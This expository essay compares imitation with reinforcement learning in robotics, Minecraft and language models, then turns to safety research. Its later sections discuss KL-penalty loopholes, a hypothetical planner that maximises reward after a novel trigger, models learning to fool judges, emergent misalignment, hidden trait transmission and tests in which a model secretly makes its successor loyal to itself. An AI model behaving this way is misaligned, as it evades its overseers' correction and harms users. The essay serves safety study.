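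Physical Intelligence used more precise labels for its robot model π∗0.6. A second network estimated at each moment how well the robot's attempt was going, and the label recorded whether an action turned out better than expected. Judging single actions this way reduces the credit a poor action gets when the attempt happens to succeed. The training data included demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and people's corrections. According to *π∗0.6* (2025), the method more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the harder tasks, and roughly halved its failures. Part of this improvement came from the robot's own practice, which goes beyond copying.

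### What prediction requires

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that predicting people can require more ability than being one of them. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, such as "8,633, 89, 97". Its author only had to choose pairs of primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right receives each product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder.

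Ordinary text contains similar problems. A scientist reports what an instrument measured, but a model has to predict the result from the description of the experiment. A poet may spend an hour on a line that a model has to predict without that hour of thought. Making a spelling mistake takes no skill, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowledge of that person. Reaching the lowest possible log loss on human text is therefore far beyond any human's ability, and the objective still rewards improvement after a network reaches human level.

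The argument shows how hard the task is, not how well a network will do it. A model could also lower its loss by predicting next week's lottery numbers, but training does not produce a model that can. A network of limited size may lower its loss more by learning common patterns in text than by learning to factor large numbers.

A model that predicts people extremely well may not use that ability to outperform them. If it perfectly predicted a world chess champion's moves, it would play at the champion's level, whereas Stockfish, whose developers built it to win, plays much better than any champion. The model shows its extra ability only when the text gives it a chance to, for example when a product appears before its factors or a game record gives the winner before the moves. In the second case, the developer is again asking for behaviour labelled as successful.

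### Sutton and Patel

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, doubts that imitation leads to real intelligence. In his view, a model that mimics people has no goal, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. He also argues that it can't learn from the results of its actions, because training compares its output only with what a person wrote. A clone whose action fails will therefore do the same thing next time.

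Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, later set out the best case for this position in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. In this argument, a model of what people say next is not a model of what happens when somebody acts, so it has to rely on concepts that people have already invented. A model trained only on text from 1900 could not come up with relativity. Developers use most of their computing power to run models for users, and the models learn nothing during that time. Human data is also limited, and even when developers add reinforcement learning, people design the tasks.

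Patel replies that imitation can still be a useful start for learning from outcomes. Models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Patel argues that nobody could have trained them to do it from scratch. It matters less whether the pretrained model counts as a "world model" than whether it helps the next stage of training. Patel also describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, where the reward depends on how well the model predicted the token. That comparison does not answer Sutton, because the reward still measures agreement with a person, but Patel's case depends on imitation being a useful start.

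Patel and Sutton partly agree. Patel accepts that current models learn inefficiently from experience, since a reward at the end of an attempt provides roughly one bit of information, even if the attempt was tens of thousands of tokens long. He also expects later systems to learn continually, as Sutton wants. They disagree about whether a clone is a worthwhile step towards such systems.

AlphaGo started by learning from human games, while AlphaZero used none. Both became better than any person, and AlphaZero was the stronger of the two, so human data was unnecessary in Go. But when a program plays Go against itself, one side always wins, so even random play produces a reward to learn from. In most other tasks, random behaviour produces a reward less reliably.

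### Minecraft with and without a cloned start

Collecting a log in Minecraft requires holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions while facing a tree. Baker and colleagues estimate that a random policy has a one in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this. At three seconds per attempt, it would take about 110 billion years on average to collect its first log. A clone that had learned to keep attacking with probability 0.95 at each step would succeed about once in 22 attempts, and reinforcement learning could then make it succeed more often.

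Baker and colleagues measured the difference with the Minecraft clone they had trained on inferred actions. Its new goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a game, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than twenty minutes. They rewarded the clone for each item on the way, with larger rewards for later items, and trained it over about 1.3 million games, or nearly 25 years of play.

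With random initial weights, the policy got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Starting from the clone, it reached a reward of about 13 and learned every step up to mining iron ore and making a furnace. It did not learn to smelt the iron, probably because the clone almost never tried. The researchers then started from a version of the clone fine-tuned on videos of people beginning a new game, and the reward rose to 25. In both cases they penalised the policy for straying from the clone, because without the penalty it lost skills it would need later.

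The table compares the best policy with people who had the same goal and the same ten minutes.

| Item | Games in which the policy got it | Games in which people got it |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The policy matched or beat the players on the first two items, but people remained much better at the final step. Cloning alone, even with the same fine-tuning, had produced crafting tables at only about an eleventh of the paid players' rate. The experiment strongly supports Patel's claim that imitation can make learning from outcomes possible. It also gives Sutton some support, since copying alone left the model far worse than the people it copied.

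### A robot that beats its operators

Robots can practise less than game-playing programs because every attempt takes real time and wears out the equipment. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two small networks to improve on a large cloned policy instead of retraining the policy itself through practice. They first trained the clone, a Physical Intelligence model called π0.6, on one to ten hours of demonstrations of each task, then left it unchanged. During practice, the clone produced a short sequence of actions and one of the small networks adjusted it. The other network estimated how likely each adjustment was to lead to success. A person marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

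The team concentrated on the hardest few seconds of four tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger, and plugging in an Ethernet cable. Each task took between 15 minutes and five hours of robot time to practise. Practice made the robot up to three times as fast in these phases and raised its success rate on the screw task from 20% to 65%.

On the Ethernet task, half of the trained policy's insertions were faster than any of the operators' demonstrations. The clone often approached the socket, backed off and tried again. After practice, the robot usually pushed the plug straight in, and if the plug caught on the edge, the robot pressed and wiggled it. No demonstration contained that wiggle, so the robot could not have learned it just by removing noise from the demonstrations or labelling them by quality.

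Xu and colleagues also trained the clone on people's corrections, as in DAgger. Its success rate on the Ethernet task became about as high, but it gained much less speed because it was still copying people. HIL-SERL, which had done so well in its developers' own tests, failed to learn the Ethernet task. It starts without a large clone and chooses one action at a time, and both differences may have contributed. Replacing the clone's summary of the scene with that of an ordinary image network halved the rate of successful insertions, and a version without action chunks could not reliably match the original clone.

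Generalist reports a similar result for GEN-1, which can work faster than its demonstrations and folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. The company credits learning from experience, faster pretraining data and changes to how the model runs, but does not measure their separate effects.

### New abilities or old ones

A program can often check whether a language model's answer is right and give a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers disagree about whether training on such rewards gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Many measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

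Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models did on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

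Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a model might solve problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2% before training, then solve A on 90% and never solve B afterwards. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could solve only A.

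Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The original model had solved 25 of these problems and gave at least one valid argument for 24 of them. The researchers also found that distillation from a stronger model, which is a form of cloning, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

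Other results support the same conclusion. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched standard reinforcement learning by sampling from the original model in a better way, without any training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined 20 released models and found that most of their gains came from finishing within the length limit or answering more reliably. Problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. The original model might have solved some of these with more attempts, so the contribution from problems it could not solve at all may be even smaller.

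There is also a simple reason why training on rewards has trouble with the hardest problems. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and attempt i influences training in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.65 and the failures get −0.38 each. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would get no signal from more than 99% of such groups. The Minecraft policy had the same difficulty with smelting iron.

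Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first fine-tuned a model on a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the model's limit. They then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. This raised the rate of success within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ability, and reinforcement learning may have made it reliable. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found something similar in small models that had to combine simple operations. Models that had mastered every operation could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training, but a modest number of demonstrated combinations fixed this.

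Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best explanation of the conflicting results, because they controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning never increased how many of these problems the models could solve in 128 attempts. But after reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained models could occasionally solve, the models could solve more problems of that length and longer. Similarly, reinforcement learning could build on unfamiliar subject matter when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

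On this account, popular mathematics tests show few new abilities because pretraining already covers that kind of problem well. Tasks it covers less well should show more, and *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to search for information did better in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen. The training method also matters. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model solved three competition problems that neither the original model nor a conventionally trained one could solve. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found that rewarding correct answers helped small models much more than training them to favour answers to which they already assigned high probability.

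Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest systems have since gone well beyond competition problems. OpenAI's November 2026 record of its pretraining losses includes a model that began to produce major results on open problems in mathematics. A model that solves an open problem has done better on it than all the people it copied, because none of them had the answer and a majority vote among them could not have supplied it.

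Such results do not show whether reinforcement learning added an ability or strengthened one the model already had, and over long arguments the distinction may not matter much. If a proof needs 10,000 correct decisions, a pretrained model that gets each one right with probability 0.99 would complete it about once in 10⁴³ attempts, by the formula in LeCun's argument. If further training raised that probability to 0.9999, more than a third of attempts would succeed. The pretrained model could already get each step right, but nobody could have found the whole proof by sampling from it.

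## What learning from people means for safety

Most capable language models are first trained to imitate human text and then trained on rewards. Whether starting with imitation makes them safer depends on what they learned from people and how much of it remains after the later training.

### The case for imitation

A clone that predicts people well takes each action about as often as they do. If almost no driver would steer into a crowd, a good clone of drivers will almost never do it either. Its methods are also familiar, which makes them easier to check. Since the log loss doesn't depend on an action's results, training never favours an action because it achieves a goal by harming others. By contrast, a car trained only to arrive quickly might learn to force other cars off the road.

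In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They respond to six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator. One comes from David Krueger, who suggested in 2019 that a planner pursuing a goal is a simple explanation of human behaviour, so a network trained to imitate people might come to contain one. The log loss penalises differences from the demonstrator's recorded actions, which should count against a planner far more capable than the demonstrator, but not against one that acts exactly like the demonstrator until something new happens.

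### The case against

People also lie, cheat and threaten each other, and a faithful clone would do so as often as people do. That may be too often for a system with many users. Suppose a typical person would help with something seriously harmful in one in 100,000 conversations. A clone that has 100 million conversations a day would do so 1,000 times a day. Users can also make such behaviour more likely by writing the kind of opening that usually comes before it.

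A language model copies a mixture of authors, and to reach a low loss it has to predict the writing of fraudsters as well as nurses. Yudkowsky's argument about prediction implies that this may take abilities that neither group has. A network that predicts a kind character's words need not share that character's values, just as an actor can play a saint without being one. Developers use fine-tuning to select a helpful character. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that this selection works on current models, but calls it a risky plan for superintelligence because the theory behind it only partly describes AI behaviour.

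### The debate over ruthless superintelligence

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), accepts much of the case for imitation but is still very pessimistic. Byrnes thinks an AI could plausibly achieve impressive feats only by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about a chosen outcome, a method Byrnes calls consequentialism. Current language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. Search lacks this restraint, so a program that maximises a person's happiness might forcibly drug them, and a penalty for lying may only teach it not to get caught.

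Byrnes then argues that imitation cannot produce superintelligence. Over thousands of years, people invented language, science and industry without any outside training data. Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for an equivalent time. To build new fields of knowledge, they would have to keep updating their weights, and something would have to select which ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the selection must depend on results, because otherwise errors would build up. After enough updates, little of the human starting point would remain. So either language models stay imitators and another kind of AI overtakes them, or developers turn them into consequentialists. Byrnes expects ruthless AI in both cases unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

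Several readers disagreed. One said that people also learn from results, but their social instincts restrain them, and a model that starts from human imitation might keep similar restraints. Another proposed repeating the training in good character throughout, so that its influence never disappears. Byrnes replied that such training relies on a pattern in human text, where people who promise to be honest usually are. The further the weights move from pretraining, the less reason to expect the pattern to hold. Using a fixed model as a judge would not solve this, since a model under powerful training could learn to fool the judge.

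A third reader pointed out that coding agents could often pass a test by editing it, but usually solve the problem instead. Byrnes thinks this is compatible with the theory, because human text contains many examples of people pursuing goals honestly.

Byrnes also described evidence that would be hard to explain on his view. The clearest example would be a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, from random weights, that was not ruthless. A less decisive example would be results that the pretrained model had almost no chance of producing, such as one in 10¹⁰⁰, even with the best sampling methods. He cited the pass@k results of Yue, Chen and colleagues as evidence that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability.

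Language models now solve open problems in mathematics, so they can go further beyond human data than the post suggests. They still work on questions people posed, in fields people created, so this doesn't refute the argument about the sealed box. But if reinforcement learning supplies more of their ability than Byrnes thought, his reasoning implies that imitation does less to make them safe.

### A penalty for leaving the clone

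The usual way to keep a model close to its clone during reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward. In the form given by *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), training maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the reward, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the clone and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

which on-policy distillation also uses to compare a student with its teacher. Here x can stand for a whole answer, and the divergence grows as π puts more probability on answers that the clone would rarely give.

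Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises this objective:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the clone would never give stays impossible, however high its reward. But a network trained with the log loss rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero.

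The KL penalty measures how unusual a behaviour is for the clone, not how much harm it does. Suppose the clone would delete a company's backups once in 10,000 times. Making the deletion nearly certain incurs a penalty of log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. If the deletion is part of a 1,000-token answer and the rest of the answer stays the same, the average is under 0.01 nats per token. A harmless change of style can be penalised more. If the model chooses between two equally good words at every token, and training raises the probability of one of them from 0.5 to 0.6, the penalty is 0.02 nats per token, or 20 nats over the whole answer.

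The penalty's strength, β, also has a sharp threshold. If the decisive action earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the formula gives it a probability of 1.5% with β = 0.2, 69% with β = 0.1 and 99.998% with β = 0.05. A developer who chooses β by looking at ordinary answers may not notice which side of the threshold a rare action is on.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* identifies another weakness when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a faulty reward model gives 10,000 points to a meaningless answer that the clone would produce once in 10¹² attempts. Raising that answer's probability to one in a thousand adds 10 points to the average reward but increases the KL divergence from the clone by only 0.02 nats. The policy can therefore earn a high average reward without improving its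 ordinary answers.

### When the clone meets something new

The penalty keeps the policy close to a model of people, but the policy can still be far from people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the gap between these two distances can be arbitrarily large. If no person would ever delete the backups but the clone gives that action a probability of one in 10,000, the error adds only 0.0001 nats to the clone's log loss. A policy that always deletes the backups is then 9.2 nats from the clone but infinitely far from people.

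Cohen and colleagues then prove that this gap can persist in an ideal imitator with any amount of data. Their imitator considers every pattern of behaviour that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. One hypothesis it considers is that the demonstrators always act as they have so far. Another is that they act that way until some event happens for the first time, such as an email to the White House, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Both hypotheses fit every recorded action equally well, so the recordings cannot lower the weight of the second relative to the first.

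The second hypothesis needs a longer program, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best actions. If this takes 100 extra bits, a policy can switch to maximising reward after the event and incur a total penalty of at most about 69 nats, however long it acts. Over a million tokens, that averages 0.00007 nats per token. More recordings help very little, because new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. This hypothesis is the planner that the recordings could not rule out. The AI is extremely unlikely to act like the planner if it only samples from the imitator, but reinforcement learning can find that behaviour. Cohen can therefore consistently argue that imitation is probably safe and that a penalty based on an imitator may not be.

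Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so the researchers also tested a real model. In a written conversation, the language model Mixtral played a student and a policy trained from Mixtral played the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers set a fixed limit on the policy's total divergence from Mixtral over each 256-token conversation, because a constant penalty per token had either failed to restrain the policy or stopped it from learning.

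When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the clone, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply reliably earned half a point. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because the clone readily continues a silence once it has begun. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time. Ten nats is enough to make a pattern nearly certain if the clone would produce it once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

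Longer conversations had at least as high a proportion of silent replies as shorter ones with the same total divergence budget, even though their divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore monitor total divergence as well as the per-token average. The experiment does not confirm the whole theorem, because silence is a simple pattern for reasons unrelated to its reward, and a teacher that stays silent is not catastrophic.

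One reply to the theorem is that a model that can work out what earns reward in a new situation should also be able to work out how people would normally behave there. Real networks may predict this behaviour more confidently than the ideal imitator, which gives weight to every possibility. But rewards may still apply in situations where human habits offer no guide. For example, people could recognise a cure for malaria even if finding it took steps that no person would have thought of.

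### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the clone with a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. Suppose one hypothesis says that drivers at a junction turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and another gives 0.5 to each. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3, and asks a person what to do the remaining 0.2 of the time.

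If the true description of the demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Staying close to this imitator is then at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator, and it rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version. Comparing several trained networks might approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

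### How bad examples spread

Fine-tuning can change a clone's character without any reinforcement learning. In 2025 Jan Betley and others found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of deliberately insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

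The team thinks this happens because pretraining teaches a model many characters, and fine-tuning makes some of them more prominent. If an assistant keeps giving harmful advice about cars, its answers fit a malicious character better than a helpful one, and a malicious character also behaves badly on other subjects. To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

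The effect also appeared when the team rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, so reinforcement learning can bring out such a character too. But the effect was easy to reverse in the model trained on insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

Smaller models show the same pattern. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), over 95% of OLMo 3 7B's answers were aligned before fine-tuning, and over 40% were misaligned after training on bad advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with less than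 0.5% after training on good advice.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the human text behind the effect. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not produce coherent misalignment, even when they were tidied into answers to questions. But when a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the pages, up to 10.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the new text was based on random pages. Both the subject matter and the form of the text therefore contribute. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gives the assistant a character the model learned in pretraining. Since language models wrote the harmful examples in these experiments, the results are weaker evidence about demonstrations written by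 people.

Mixing good examples into the fine-tuning data seems to reduce misalignment, but a test that doesn't resemble the bad examples can miss what the model learned from them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, with a rate of 18%. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were trained on mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. They appeared aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the instructions mentioned coding, and did so more often when more of the training data was insecure code.

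Checking the data is not always enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. Developers who use a language model as the demonstrator may therefore get a clone with habits that no reader could find in the recordings.

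### What models learn from text about AI

Pretraining text also describes how AI systems behave, in news, research and fiction. A model continuing a conversation as an AI assistant may use these descriptions to predict what the assistant would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. They removed most of it for one model. For two others they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well.

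The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The questions came in two sets, and the invented documents covered the situations in only one. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Text about AI | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
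|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The benefit carried over to situations that the documents did not cover, but the harm from adding bad examples did not. Tice and colleagues suggest that good examples help because many show an AI considering and rejecting a harmful action, whereas a model trained without text about AI has had little practice with such choices.

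The difference persisted after all the models were fine-tuned on the same conversations and preferences and instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with added examples of good behaviour. The model with added examples of bad behaviour also did better than the one with ordinary text, so early exposure to bad conduct does not always leave a model worse off. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. The added examples lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by two to four percentage points.

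The researchers tested whether models chose the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. These models were too weak for them to test long tasks. They also trained only one model for each main condition and did not try reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a method developers now use heavily. When they tested whether the added good examples would protect a model from emergent misalignment, they found no benefit.
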